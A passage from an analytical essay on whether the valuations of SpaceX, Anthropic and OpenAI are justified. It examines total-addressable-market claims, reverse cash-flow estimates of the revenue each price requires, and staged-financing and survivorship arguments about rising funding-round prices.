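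capefearadvisors also points out that SpaceX attaches no year to its total, although the inputs range from a 2025 price to a 2030 forecast. It is therefore unclear when, even in principle, the market would reach $28.5 trillion. SpaceX itself cautions investors "not to give undue weight" to its market data.

The SpaceX and Anthropic figures are both close to $30 trillion, but they may measure different things. Anthropic reportedly counted work that AI could do, while SpaceX may have counted online shopping and telephone bills. If so, the similarity is a coincidence, and neither figure is evidence for the other.

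### Market sizes and claims about general intelligence

AI companies also make claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. In its business description, SpaceX writes that AI is "rapidly converging toward AGI". The company expects AGI to be valuable because human-like intelligence could be copied without limit, and it sees potential for scientific discovery and "societal abundance".

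Claims about AGI and "abundance" are part of a company's story, but they are not market sizes. Outsiders can question how a company defined its total addressable market and redo the calculation, but they can't do this for "abundance", which has no price. A company could raise its stated market size without mentioning AGI. It could also emphasize AGI more from one round to the next without changing its stated market size, and comparing market sizes over time would miss that change.

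A company's market estimate can also differ from the story it tells. In the same prospectus, SpaceX describes AI as an amplifier of human ingenuity and "not as a substitute for human minds", which fits poorly with a market made up of wages that AI would replace. Yet it is developing Macrohard, a system of AI agents meant to carry out entire business processes. The $28.5 trillion estimate leaves out the most ambitious parts of SpaceX's story. Axios' *SpaceX's galaxy math* notes that it excludes any revenue from settling Mars.

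### Are the figures believable?

Critics usually start by comparing the figures with the size of the economy. SpaceX's stated market is about a quarter of world output, and the Stanford economist Ryan Cummings called the figure "farcical" in an interview with Axios. Fred Hickey, who writes an investment newsletter, made a similar point about Anthropic by noting that annual US output is $32.5 trillion. Levine (2026), in *SpaceX Investors Can't Complain*, joked that every company has had roughly the same upper limit, because they all sell things to people on Earth for money.

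These comparisons show how large the numbers are, but they don't prove them impossible. A TAM counts sales, while economic output counts only the value each business adds to what it buys from others. Because businesses sell to each other, an economy's total sales are much larger than its output. The figures also cover most of the world, not just the United States.

Oninvest reported that Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University known for valuing companies, found SpaceX's estimates of the launch and satellite communications markets plausible. But he thought a $26 trillion AI market would require AI to replace almost the entire workforce.

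Whether Damodaran's conclusion is right depends on what AI work costs. World output is about $120 trillion a year, so if wages make up roughly half of that, they total about $60 trillion. AI that cost as much as the people it replaced could reach $26 trillion in sales by taking over a little less than half of all paid work. At half the price, it would have to take over nearly all paid work, or $52 trillion of current wages. Since employers need a discount to switch, Damodaran's conclusion is reasonable if the sales come from replacing existing work. It is weaker if AI also does a great deal of work that nobody pays for today.

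Damodaran replaced the $26 trillion figure for the AI market with a range starting at $3 trillion, according to fnnews (2026). Even $3 trillion is more than the 191 American technology companies earned in a year. He valued SpaceX at $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion, less than the company was seeking but still one of the highest valuations in the world.

Competition would be a problem even if the market were as large as SpaceX says. The analyst David Trainer, cited in a later Fortune (2026) article on the SpaceX listing, notes that large markets attract large competitors. Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI all want the same revenue, and they can't all win it. Brunicki, who accepts the argument for counting wages, expects Anthropic's share to come under pressure as companies adopt specialized models built on cheaper open-source systems. Such competition also lowers prices, which reduces the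 market's dollar value.

The usual reply is that a total addressable market is a ceiling, not a forecast. Anthropic reportedly hopes for close to $200 billion in annual sales by the end of the decade, which is less than 1% of a $30 trillion market. Brunicki told Nolan that professional investors will treat the market figure as a kind of mission statement and build their own models from contracts, products and likely sales. He thought individual investors were more likely to take it at face value.

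That reply is correct, but it makes the figure much less useful as a reason to pay a higher price. If the company expects to win less than 1% of its market, the argument for that price rests almost entirely on why it will win that share, which the TAM doesn't address. The other reply, that models now do whole tasks, is stronger because it concerns what customers will buy. It justifies counting some wages, but not counting them at full value or assuming that one company will receive them.

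Companies run little legal risk by choosing a generous definition of their market. The SEC can in theory challenge exaggerated claims, but Dorothy Lund, a professor at Columbia Law School, told Axios that it was very unlikely to do so with SpaceX. In 2024, however, the agency settled with a small biotechnology company that it had accused of misleading investors about its market potential and sales prospects.

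### Did any one company's market grow from round to round?

Testing whether a company needs a larger promised market to get a higher valuation requires at least two market-size figures from the same company, given at different valuations and calculated in the same way. Uber's $6 trillion and Anthropic's reported $30 trillion can't be used for this because the companies are in different businesses.

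SpaceX's figure comes from two dates within a single share sale. Reuters' *SpaceX conquered the stars, now eyes bigger opportunity in AI* (2026) reported on April 23 that a version of the filing put the market at as much as $28.5 trillion, and the public filing of May 20 gave the same number. Anthropic's $30 trillion figure dates from three months after its latest funding round. Identifying a trend would require comparable figures from Anthropic's earlier fundraising or from OpenAI's rounds, but start-ups generally show such material to investors in confidence.

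SpaceX's story has also grown to include AI. In its prospectus, the company calls connectivity its "first trillion-dollar market" and says it believes the next is AI computing. In a University of Maryland article (2026), Brent Goldfarb, a professor of entrepreneurship, also observes that a company best known for rockets now places its largest opportunity in AI. The article describes the whole $26.5 trillion as a market for AI computing in orbit, but SpaceX assigned only $2.4 trillion to AI infrastructure of any kind.

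Without AI, SpaceX's stated market would be about $2 trillion, so the merger with xAI made the stated market roughly 14 times as large. AI made up 93% of the later stated market, but xAI accounted for only 20% of the merged company's value. Outside investors didn't set that split in value, but it suggests that even the people presenting the larger market didn't price the two businesses in proportion to their markets.

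A company can also go public with a modest stated market and enlarge it later. Amazon's 1997 prospectus described a worldwide book market of $90 billion, and the company went on to sell far more than books.

Anthropic's price is already high compared with the market for business software. The newsletter capefearadvisors quotes forecasts, without references, that businesses will spend $1.1 trillion to $1.4 trillion a year on software by 2030. If Anthropic were certain to have all of that as annual revenue in ten years, it would be worth about $1.4 trillion to $1.7 trillion today, again assuming a value of five times revenue and a return of 15% a year. Its May 2026 valuation of $965 billion is more than half of that, which is very high for a company with strong competitors.

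On these assumptions, investors in the May round must have expected Anthropic to earn money from more than today's software budgets, whether or not anyone had shown them a larger TAM. But they did not need to assume a $30 trillion market. With a $3 trillion market, the low end of Damodaran's estimate for SpaceX's AI business, the same calculation gives a valuation ceiling of about $3.7 trillion, nearly four times the valuation at which they invested.

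## What future revenue does each price assume?

OpenAI's revenue would have to reach about $1.32 trillion a year within ten years to justify its March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, if investors want a 15% annual return and a quarter of revenue ends up as spare cash. On the same assumptions, Anthropic would need $1.47 trillion to justify its $965 billion valuation. If investors accept a 10% return and the companies keep 40% of revenue as spare cash, the required revenue falls to $347 billion for OpenAI and $386 billion for Anthropic. Peterson calculated these figures with a reverse cash-flow valuation, which starts with the price and solves for the revenue that would justify it, instead of forecasting a company's cash to derive a price. The method still requires the analyst to choose the return, the cash margin and the number of years.

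### The calculation step by step

The method relies on free cash flow, which is what remains of revenue after operating costs, taxes, capital spending and working capital. A company's operations are worth all the free cash flow they will ever produce, with later cash counting for less. Peterson's formula sets that total equal to the price:

```
λP = sum over years t = 1 to T of [ R_t × m_t ÷ (1 + r)^t ]
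     + q × R_T × m_T × (1 + g) ÷ [ (r − g) × (1 + r)^T ]

where  R_t = R_0 × (R_T ÷ R_0)^(t/T)
       m_t = m_0 + (m_T − m_0) × t/T
```

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in Peterson's reference case |
|---|---|---|
| P | post-money valuation | $852 billion or $965 billion |
| λ | share of P that the operations must justify | 1 |
| T | number of years modeled in detail | 10 |
| R_0 | annual sales pace at the start | $24 billion or $47 billion |
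| R_t | revenue in year t | grows by a constant percentage |
| R_T | revenue in the final year | the unknown |
| m_t | free cash flow as a share of revenue in year t | rises evenly from m_0 to m_T |
| m_0, m_T | that share at the start and in the final year | −10% and 25% |
| r | yearly return that investors require | 15% |
| g | yearly growth of cash after year T | 2% |
| q | share of the value after year T that counts | 1 |

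The first line of the formula adds up the cash from the first ten years. The second, called the terminal value, covers the cash from all later years. Solving the equation means guessing the year-ten revenue, calculating the resulting value, and adjusting the guess until that value matches the price. The table shows the solution for OpenAI.

| Year | Revenue | Cash margin | Free cash flow | Value today |
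|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $36 billion | −6.5% | −$2.3 billion | −$2.0 billion |
| 3 | $80 billion | 0.5% | $0.4 billion | $0.3 billion |
| 5 | $178 billion | 7.5% | $13 billion | $7 billion |
| 7 | $397 billion | 14.5% | $58 billion | $22 billion |
| 10 | $1,321 billion | 25% | $330 billion | $82 billion |
| all later years | grows 2% a year | 25% | grows 2% a year | $640 billion |
| **Total, including years not shown** | | | | **$852 billion** |

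The terminal value starts from year eleven's cash, which is $330 billion plus 2%, or $337 billion. Dividing that by 13%, the required return minus the growth rate, gives a value of about $2.6 trillion as of year ten. Discounting that at 15% a year for ten years gives $640 billion today. About three quarters of each company's valuation, OpenAI's and Anthropic's, therefore comes from cash expected after year ten.

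The first seven years together account for less than 5% of OpenAI's value, so current sales have little direct effect on the result. Doubling starting sales lowers the required year-ten revenue by only 2% to 3%. OpenAI's annualized revenue had reached about $50 billion by September 2026, well above the $36 billion on this path for year one, yet the company would still need annual revenue of well over a trillion dollars by year ten. Fast sales growth can justify a much higher price, but mostly because it changes what investors expect a decade later.

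### How much the assumptions matter

Peterson varied the assumptions while keeping both valuations fixed. Each row of the table changes only what it names.

| Assumptions | OpenAI, year-ten revenue | Anthropic, year-ten revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Reference: 15% return, 25% margin | $1.32 trillion | $1.47 trillion |
| 40% margin | $797 billion | $879 billion |
| 10% return | $571 billion | $638 billion |
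| 10% return and 40% margin | $347 billion | $386 billion |
| Losses for five years, no cash until year seven | $1.44 trillion | $1.63 trillion |
| Only half the value after year ten counts | $2.17 trillion | $2.39 trillion |

The required return has the largest effect because much of the cash arrives late. If free cash flow keeps growing after year ten, each dollar of it in that year adds $1.94 of terminal value at a 15% required return and $4.92 at 10%.

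A 15% return is stricter than some analysts use. Damodaran, the finance professor who valued SpaceX, uses 10% for Anthropic, and PitchBook uses 12%. But a 40% cash margin is generous. Peterson compared it with the 2025 financial years of the business-software company ServiceNow, which turned 34.5% of its revenue into cash after buying property and equipment, and the consulting firm Accenture, which turned 15.6%. Counting share-based pay as a cost lowers those figures to 19.7% and 12.6%. A 10% return with a 25% margin is more believable than either extreme, and under those assumptions each company would need revenue of about $600 billion a year.

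Neither AI company has yet shown that it can sustain such a margin. Anthropic's computing costs have fallen from more than 250% of quarterly revenue to 48%, according to *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* (Damodaran, 2026). That leaves 52 cents of each dollar for staff, sales, taxes and everything else. The company has also committed to spending hundreds of billions of dollars on future computing, and Peterson notes that it must pay for most of its infrastructure even if it doesn't use it. If sales disappoint, the margin will fall and the revenue needed to justify the price will rise.

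OpenAI may burn far more cash in its early years than the reference case assumes. The Financial Times reported a private OpenAI projection of $278 billion in negative free cash flow from 2026 to 2030. Including losses of that size in the first five years raises the company's requirement from $1.32 trillion to $1.63 trillion.

In *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, Phalippou (2026) argues that the inputs to valuation models usually matter far more than the mathematics, and doubts that anyone can describe the AI industry five years from now. Peterson's results support the first point, since one price for Anthropic corresponds to anything from $386 billion to more than $2 trillion of revenue. These objections weaken a forecast of Anthropic's value more than a reverse calculation, which only shows which combinations of revenue, margin and return would fit the price. Still, a single "required revenue"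 figure is nearly meaningless without its assumptions.

### What a higher price adds

Peterson's formula, with the reference assumptions, gives a required year-ten revenue of about $580 billion for Anthropic's February 2026 round, which valued the company at $380 billion. For the May round, it gives $1.47 trillion. The jump in Anthropic's run rate between the two rounds had almost no direct effect on the required revenue.

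Peterson also tested prices under discussion in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI was reportedly seeking $30 billion at a pre-money valuation of $1.4 trillion, or $1.43 trillion post-money, and several investors expected Anthropic to go public at $2 trillion or more. At those prices, with everything else unchanged, the two companies' combined requirement rises from $2.79 trillion to $5.37 trillion in the reference case. With a 10% return and a 40% margin, it rises from $733 billion to $1.41 trillion.

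The revenue a company must earn in year ten rises roughly in proportion to its valuation. In the reference case, each extra dollar of valuation adds about $1.60 to that revenue. With the lower return and higher margin, it adds about 42 cents.

The $2 trillion figure for Anthropic now looks too high. The company's November 10 filing gave a target of up to $1.4 trillion, according to Phalippou. At that price, Anthropic would need year-ten revenue of about $2.2 trillion under the formula's reference case, or about $570 billion with a 10% return and a 40% margin.

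### Would customers spend enough?

Peterson compared these requirements with three assumed totals for worldwide spending by final customers on AI software and services in 2036, including payment for work that AI completes. The totals are illustrations, not forecasts. The research firm Gartner expects AI spending of about $1 trillion in 2026, although it defines the market differently and may count some sales between businesses. Growing from that figure to $5 trillion by 2036 would take about 17% a year. The table shows the combined share of each total that OpenAI and Anthropic would need.

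| Valuations | Return and margin | Combined revenue | Share of $2 trillion | Share of $5 trillion | Share of $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $852 billion and $965 billion | 15%, 25% | $2.79 trillion | 140% | 56% | 28% |
| $1.43 trillion and $2 trillion | 15%, 25% | $5.37 trillion | 269% | 107% | 54% |
| $852 billion and $965 billion | 10%, 40% | $733 billion | 37% | 15% | 7% |
| $1.43 trillion and $2 trillion | 10%, 40% | $1.41 trillion | 71% | 28% | 14% |

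In the reference case, even the existing valuations would require more than 100% of a $2 trillion market, which is impossible. A smaller required share can still be implausible, because some of what customers pay goes to firms that build applications on the models, and rival model developers take part of the rest. If 70% of a $5 trillion market reached model developers, OpenAI and Anthropic would need 80% of that revenue to collect their 56% of the whole market.

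Subscriptions would cover little of the required revenue. Peterson imagines OpenAI with 200 million consumer subscriptions, about four times the number it reported in February 2026, and 100 million business seats, about eleven times the number reported then. At current prices, these would bring in $52.8 billion a year. Customers who pay by usage would have to supply the other $1.27 trillion in the reference case, or $295 billion assuming a 10% return and a 40% margin. Usage can also grow much faster than revenue. On the cloud platform Vercel, the volume of text that OpenAI's models processed nearly doubled from June to July 2026, while its value at list prices rose only about 15%.

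AI companies could instead sell finished work, which is the argument for counting wages as part of their market. They would get a larger share of what customers spend, but probably at a lower margin, because they would have to pay to deliver the work. If the final margin were 15%, close to Accenture's, the combined revenue needed to justify the existing valuations would rise from $2.79 trillion to $4.85 trillion. A company's price can therefore remain hard to justify even if entering a larger market raises its revenue.

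### The big market delusion

In the reference case, OpenAI would need 26% of a $5 trillion market and Anthropic 29%. Investors in other AI companies are counting on the same market, so the shares that all the companies need might add up to more than 100%, even though either of these two alone might seem possible for a leading company.

*The Big Market Delusion* (Cornell and Damodaran, 2020) describes how the prices of competing start-ups can together assume more revenue than their market will produce, without any single investor being foolish. Suppose seven start-ups enter a market that will be worth $100 billion a year, and each convinces its backers that it will win 30%. Any one of them could be right, but together their prices assume $210 billion of revenue a year, more than twice what customers will spend.

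Cornell and Damodaran think overconfidence keeps founders and investors from lowering their expectations as rivals appear, as fully rational people would, because starting or backing a new company attracts people who overrate their own chances. Each may even agree that the companies are too expensive as a group, but believe the problem is the other companies. High prices then draw in more competitors, which lowers everyone's margins. Although the group is overpriced, a few winners can still turn out to have been cheap. Damodaran expects the overpricing to be worse in larger markets, since they attract more entrants.

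Damodaran first tested the idea on online advertising, in *Big Markets, Over Confidence and the Macro Delusion!* (2015). For each listed company in that business, he calculated the revenue it would need in ten years to justify its market price. Investors then valued Facebook's operations at about $246 billion. With a 9% return and its existing operating margin of 32%, the company needed about $129 billion of revenue in 2025, including $118 billion from advertising. Together, the companies he examined needed $523 billion from online advertising. Worldwide spending on it was $138 billion in 2014, and his optimistic estimate for 2025 was $466 billion. The $523 billion also left out private companies such as Snapchat, so the true total was higher. He concluded that the group was overpriced.

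That conclusion now looks wrong because Damodaran's estimate of the market was too low, although his arithmetic was sound. Internet advertising reached $755.6 billion in 2025, according to PwC's *Global entertainment and media advertising revenues to hit US$1.4 trillion in 2030* (2026), 62% more than his optimistic estimate. When he repeated the exercise in 2019, he calculated that companies would need $573 billion in revenue in 2029, and the 2025 market was already well above that. This doesn't show that each company earned enough to justify its price, but the market was large enough for all of them to have done so.

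Optimists were wrong in other markets. By October 2018, the ten largest listed cannabis companies were together worth more than $48 billion, over 20 times their combined revenue. Cannabis shares then lost more than half their value in about a year (Damodaran, 2019, *The Market is Huge! Revisiting the Big Market Delusion*).

Damodaran applied the test to AI in *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* (August 2026). He put the combined price of all companies selling AI products and services at $5 trillion, which he thought was probably too low. To justify that price with a 20% operating margin, they would need about $5 trillion of revenue a year if the market took ten years to mature, and more than $8 trillion if it took fifteen. That is about five to eight times Gartner's estimate for 2026. Judging whether it is too much requires the same kind of long-range market forecast that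 failed for advertising.

Even if the total revenue these prices assume is doubtful, not every company is necessarily overpriced. In October 2026 Damodaran valued Anthropic at $1.48 trillion, more than investors had paid in May, based on expected revenue of about $1 trillion in 2036. He estimated that revenue could range from $200 billion to $1.5 trillion, according to 金融界's *幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026).

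### Why PitchBook's figure is lower

In *Anthropic*, a PitchBook research note, Rolfes (2026) estimates that the company's $965 billion valuation requires revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion, about a quarter to a third of Peterson's $1.47 trillion. Both estimates use the same valuation, but their other assumptions differ.

| | Rolfes | Peterson, reference | Peterson, lower return and higher margin |
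|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue needed | $345 billion to $450 billion | $1.47 trillion | $386 billion |
| Deadline | 2030 | 2036 | 2036 |
| Growth needed until then | 62% to 73% a year | 41% a year | 23% a year |
| Growth afterward | 3% a year | 2% a year | 2% a year |
| Required return | 12% | 15% | 10% |
| Cash margin | 30% to 35% | 25% | 40% |

Rolfes calculates that Anthropic needs $120 billion to $135 billion of free cash flow in 2030. The upper part of that range can be checked by assuming $133 billion that year, 3% annual growth in cash flow after that, and a 12% return. Anthropic's operations would then be worth about $1.5 trillion in 2030, or $965 billion four years earlier. Dividing the $120 billion to $135 billion range by the margins gives the range of revenues.

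Rolfes's earlier deadline explains much of the difference. He allows only 3% growth after 2030, so nearly all of Anthropic's expansion has to happen by then. Peterson allows about six more years of rapid growth. Four years along his reference path, Anthropic's revenue would be only about $190 billion, so Rolfes's figure, though smaller, requires more revenue by 2030. When Peterson shortened the period to five years and kept his other reference assumptions, the required revenue was $815 billion. The rest of the gap comes mainly from Rolfes's lower required return and higher margin.

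Damodaran's and Peterson's methods give close results when the inputs are similar. In August, Damodaran calculated that Anthropic would need nearly $1.2 trillion of revenue in ten years to justify a $2 trillion valuation, assuming a 10% return and a 30% operating margin after tax. Peterson's formula gives about $1.1 trillion, assuming a 10% return and a 30% cash margin.

Rolfes doesn't expect Anthropic to meet the requirement in full. In his central case, he forecasts 2030 revenue of $250 billion to $350 billion, which would make the company worth $550 billion to $875 billion, or 9% to 43% less than the valuation investors paid. In his optimistic case, revenue of $400 billion to $500 billion and higher margins would make it worth $1.15 trillion to $1.65 trillion.

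### What can support a higher price

In Peterson's formula, as in the simpler calculation at the start, the price can be higher only if investors expect more cash, expect it sooner or require a lower return. A larger market is only one possible reason for a higher price.

The other ways can have large effects. Suppose investors expect Anthropic to reach $1.47 trillion of revenue in year ten, which justifies a valuation of $965 billion in the reference case. If they came to see the company as safer and accepted a 10% return instead of 15%, the same revenue would justify about $2.2 trillion. If they kept the 15% return but expected a final margin of 40% instead of 25%, the same revenue would justify about $1.6 trillion.

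Margins cannot rise indefinitely when rivals sell similar models, and a required return is unlikely to fall by a third between rounds held three months apart. At valuations of $1.43 trillion and $2 trillion, the two companies would together need more revenue in the reference case than the entire $5 trillion market for AI software and services. Investors who kept that case's return and margin could justify both prices only if they expected customers to spend more than $5 trillion or the companies to earn money outside that market.

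## Does a higher price need a larger story?

When a company's price is already in the trillions, a larger market may be the only justification left for a higher one. But the claim that each round needs a larger story covers every round, including early ones in which the price is a small fraction of what the company promises. The argument for the claim has four steps:

1. The last price already includes the story the company told at the time.
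2. New investors pay a higher price and want a large gain on it.
3. They can get that gain only if the company ends up worth more than earlier investors needed it to be.
4. The company must therefore promise a larger outcome than before.

Anthropic's valuations show why the argument is persuasive. An investor who bought in March 2025, at $61.5 billion, and wanted to triple their money needed the company to reach about $185 billion. An investor who bought in May 2026, at $965 billion, needs about $2.9 trillion for the same gain. If Anthropic sells new shares in the meantime, the target rises. If the number of shares grows by a quarter, the May investor needs a valuation of about $3.6 trillion.

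Anthropic's valuation reached $183 billion in September 2025, so the March investors had nearly tripled their money on paper within six months. For September investors to triple theirs, the valuation would have to reach $549 billion.

A higher price does not always need a larger story, because the price also depends on the odds of success, which can improve while the promised outcome stays the same.

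The assumption that investors always want the same multiple is also doubtful. Surveys have found that venture capital investors discount forecasts by 35% to 50% a year, although they earn much less than that on average. *The risk and return of venture capital* (Cochrane, 2005) points out that such high rates make sense if the forecasts assume everything goes as planned. A success five years away must return 7.6 times the price at a discount rate of 50% a year, but only twice the price at 15%. Investors who demand three times their money at both $61.5 billion and $965 billion are treating Anthropic as equally risky each time, even though its sales grew about twentyfold in between.

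### The reply from staged financing

Investors usually fund a start-up in stages and decide after each one whether to continue. *Venture Capital as Portfolios of Compound Options* (Hillenbrand and Stafford, 2025) models each round as an option. Paying for one stage gives investors the right, but not the obligation, to pay for the next, and they do so only if they expect to gain more than it costs.

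A simple example shows how this raises prices. A company will be worth $1,000 if it passes three tests, such as building a product, finding customers and making a profit. It has a 50% chance of passing each test and is worth nothing if it fails any. Investors require an expected return of 20% per stage. The example leaves out the money the company raises along the way.

The calculation works backward from the last test. Just before that test, the company has an even chance of being worth $1,000 or nothing, so its expected value is $500. Dividing by 1.2 to allow for the 20% return gives a price of $417. The same steps give the earlier prices.

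| | Chance of reaching $1,000 | Price | Gain if every remaining test succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first test | 12.5% | $72 | 13.8 times |
| Before the second test | 25% | $174 | 5.8 times |
| Before the third test | 50% | $417 | 2.4 times |
| After the third test | 100% | $1,000 | none |

The price rises 2.4 times at each success, and the promised $1,000 never changes. Each buyer still gets a fair deal. An investor who pays $72 has an even chance of holding something worth $174, which is $87 on average, or 20% more than they paid. The rule for any stage is:

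price after success ÷ price before it = (1 + required return) ÷ chance of success

As the company becomes less risky, the multiple that investors need if it succeeds falls from 13.8 to 2.4. The argument that each round needs a larger story depends on that multiple staying fixed, so its conclusion doesn't follow.

A step of 2.4 is close to the median step-up for AI companies in 2026, and to Anthropic's recent ones. Increases of this size can therefore occur with a fixed story. But the match doesn't show that these companies kept their stories fixed, because the prices would be the same if a company doubled its promised outcome at each round.

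#### Does the required return stay at 20%?

*Valuation and Return Dynamics of New Ventures* (Berk, Green and Naik, 1998) concludes from a model of a staged project that investors require the highest return early on and less as the project nears completion. If the required return were 30%, then 20%, then 10%, the prices in the example would be $73, $189, $455 and $1,000. The price would multiply by 2.6, then 2.4, then 2.2, so the result hardly changes.

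Evidence from real companies is mixed. Cochrane estimates that average yearly returns fell from 71% for first-round investments to 51% for fourth-round ones. But *Risk and Return Characteristics of Venture Capital-Backed Entrepreneurial Companies* (Korteweg and Sorensen, 2011) finds that start-ups' exposure to stock-market swings tends to increase at later stages.

Because of that exposure, a price can rise without a new story. In Hillenbrand and Stafford's model, an early-stage company gains or loses about 2.2% for each 1% move in the Nasdaq-100, an index of large American companies, many of them in technology. A 20% rise in the index would lift the company's value by about 44%, even if the company had done nothing.

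The staged-financing reply also assumes that investors are rational. Korteweg and Sorensen take this to mean that today's valuation is the expected final payoff, adjusted for time and risk, given everything investors now know. They acknowledge that they can't test whether venture capitalists meet this standard, but see no reason to think them less sophisticated than investors in listed shares. If the assumption holds, the price changes only when time passes, required returns change or investors get new information, so a more exciting account of the same facts would not change it.

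### When the reply stops working

Success raises the price a great deal only if failure was likely. If the chance of passing a test is 90%, passing it raises the price by a third. If success is certain, the price grows by only the 20% return that investors require. In the example, a company that has passed all three tests is worth $1,000, and investors will pay $2,400 for it only if they now expect a larger outcome.

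The same reasoning limits how much of Anthropic's rise staged financing can explain. The step-ups between March 2025 and May 2026 multiply to about 12.5, which is the rise in the share price if the company issued no shares outside those rounds. At a required return of 15% a year, the price would rise about 18% over those 14 months. If the promised outcome and the required return stayed the same, investors must have come to see that outcome as about 10.6 times as likely. Because a probability can't exceed 100%, their initial estimate must have been at most about 9.4%.

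The table shows what different starting odds would imply. It assumes that in March 2035 the shares that existed in March 2025 will be worth either a single promised amount or nothing.

| Odds in March 2025 | Promised outcome | Odds needed in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $12.4 trillion | 21% |
| 5% | $5.0 trillion | 53% |
| 9.4% | $2.6 trillion | 100% |
| 20% | $1.2 trillion | impossible |

Investors who already hoped for a $5 trillion valuation in March 2025, but thought it very unlikely, could have paid the May 2026 price without a larger story. Investors who had expected a one-in-five chance of $1.2 trillion would have needed one. If the share price doubled again soon after May, even a $5 trillion valuation would not justify it, because the odds of reaching that valuation would have to exceed 100%.

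OpenAI's rise is easier to explain this way. Its share price rose about fourfold from October 2024 to March 2026, again assuming it issued no other shares. After allowing for the time that passed, the odds must have risen by a factor of 3.3, which is possible if they started at about 30% or lower.

Real investors consider a range of outcomes rather than a single prize or nothing. Strong sales can raise the price by making the best of these outcomes more likely, without adding a new one. A larger story, in the strict sense, adds an outcome that investors had not considered. Outsiders have trouble telling the two apart because investors rarely publish the odds they have in mind.

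### Why the recorded prices nearly always rise

The company in the example passed every test, but most would not. If eight such companies start out, on average four pass the first test, two pass the second and one passes the third.

| | Companies left | Price of each | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | $72 | $579 |
| After the first test | 4 | $174 | $694 |
| After the second test | 2 | $417 | $833 |
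| After the third test | 1 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The whole group gains 20% at each stage, but each survivor gains 140%. Failed companies raise no more funding rounds, so anyone who studies only the recorded prices sees only the larger gain, an effect known as survivorship bias.

Real start-ups drop out at a similar rate. Hillenbrand and Stafford follow 38,796 American start-ups that first raised venture capital between 1981 and 2016. They count 65% as written off, 27% as acquired and 8% as listed on a stock exchange. The companies that listed had a median of three rounds, and those written off had a median of one. The 65% is partly a guess, because it includes every company with no recorded outcome. The database marked only about 900 of these roughly 25,000 companies as failures, and some of the others may still be operating.

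Cochrane measured how much this distorts returns, using 16,613 funding rounds from 1987 to mid-2000. Suppose every company lists on a stock exchange as soon as its value has grown tenfold. Every recorded investment would then show the same tenfold growth, whatever the typical investment returned. But the typical return also affects what share of companies list and how long they take, so Cochrane used both to estimate the returns on all the investments, including those with no later price.

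Investments that ended in a listing or acquisition gained 698% on average, while the corrected estimate for all investments was 59% a year. Part of the gap arises because the first figure covers the whole period up to the sale and the second covers a single year. But the recorded gains were about as large for investments that had lasted one or two years as for those that had lasted five, whereas ordinary returns would have grown with time. This suggests that companies left the sample once they had reached a certain level of success.

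Even 59% a year overstates the typical return, because a few very large gains pull up the average. Cochrane's estimate of the average logarithmic return, which gives those gains less weight, was 15% a year, about the same as for large American listed companies in that period.

Korteweg and Sorensen improve on this method by estimating a company's value in months without a reported price. They treat a long gap between prices as mildly bad news, since successful companies raise money more often. Their correction cut by about 40% the estimated return that start-ups earn beyond what their market risk would justify. In their sample of 1,934 companies, the average return from one recorded valuation to the next was 95%, but the median was only 21%. A company whose price doubles at every round is therefore unusual even among those that raise again.

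Survivorship bias affects the evidence about stories as well as prices. OpenAI and Anthropic attract attention because they kept raising money at higher prices. If their stories also grew, that would not show that they needed larger stories, since companies that failed to raise may have enlarged theirs just as much. A proper test would compare the pitches of companies that raised at a higher price with those of similar companies that tried and failed.

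### How stories could raise prices by themselves

In the staged-financing model, investors use a company's story to estimate how much it would be worth if it succeeded, and evidence to estimate how likely it is to succeed. Several other theories give stories a more active role. To distinguish any of them from staged financing, researchers need cases in which only the story or only the evidence changed.

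#### Promises that founders must revise

Garud, Schildt and Lant (2014), in *Entrepreneurial Storytelling, Future Expectations, and the Paradox of Legitimacy*, argue that the stories founders tell to gain credibility can later damage it. A new company has little to show, so its founders win support with a story about its future. That story sets expectations that the company will probably miss, because the future is so uncertain. The founders then look unreliable and need a revised story to keep their backers.

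This theory gives companies a reason to tell a new story at each round, but not necessarily a larger one. A founder who has missed a target might promise a smaller market, a later date or a different product. The theory also differs from staged financing in what it predicts after a missed target. Under staged financing, if a miss lowers the odds of success, the price should fall and stay down until better results arrive. If founders can restore the price with a new account of the future and no new results, the story is what raised it. Clear cases are hard to find because a change of plan may reflect something the company has learned about its customers.

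#### Stories that spread between investors

The economist Robert Shiller argues that stories about markets are contagious and that people who hear them push prices up. If such stories drive AI valuations, prices should follow the spread of the story more closely than they follow any one company's results. They should also rise at many AI companies at once, including those that have achieved nothing new.

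A famous valuation can affect other companies' prices in the same way. Fang, Tao and Li (2025), in *Anchoring AI Capabilities in Market Valuations*, argue that OpenAI's valuations, $29 billion in early 2023 and about $80 billion a year later, became reference points for the prices of other AI start-ups. Their evidence consists of market comparisons and case studies, so it shows that the prices rose together but not why. OpenAI's success was also real evidence about its rivals' prospects, because it proved that people would pay for chatbots. That would raise a competitor's odds in the staged-financing model too.

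A better test would be publicity that contains no business news, such as the name changes some companies made during the internet boom of the late 1990s. If a start-up could raise its price by adding "AI" to its name while its product and customers stayed the same, staged financing could not explain the increase.

Contagion might also work through the supply of money, if an exciting story draws cash into venture funds that must then invest it. Korteweg and Sorensen find that start-up valuations moved closely with total venture investment. They warn that causation may run both ways, because high valuations also attract money.

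A price that soars and then crashes is weaker evidence of contagion than it looks. In *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, a review of whether AI is in a bubble, Wang and Chen (2026) note that shares in a new technology can follow this path as investors learn how valuable the technology is. They also cite research on listed industries showing that a steep rise makes a crash more likely but does not necessarily lower average returns. This is what one would expect if investors had been taking fair gambles. They still see bubble-like pricing in parts of the AI industry, including highly valued private model developers, alongside real revenue growth.

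#### Buying to resell

An investor may also pay a high price because someone else will probably pay more. Suppose two investors both think a share is worth $100. Next month, each will independently value it at either $120 or $80, with equal probability. The owner can then sell the share if the other investor values it more. There is a three in four chance that at least one of them will value it at $120, so the owner will hold or sell something worth $110 on average. Both investors will therefore pay up to $110 today for a share they think is worth $100.

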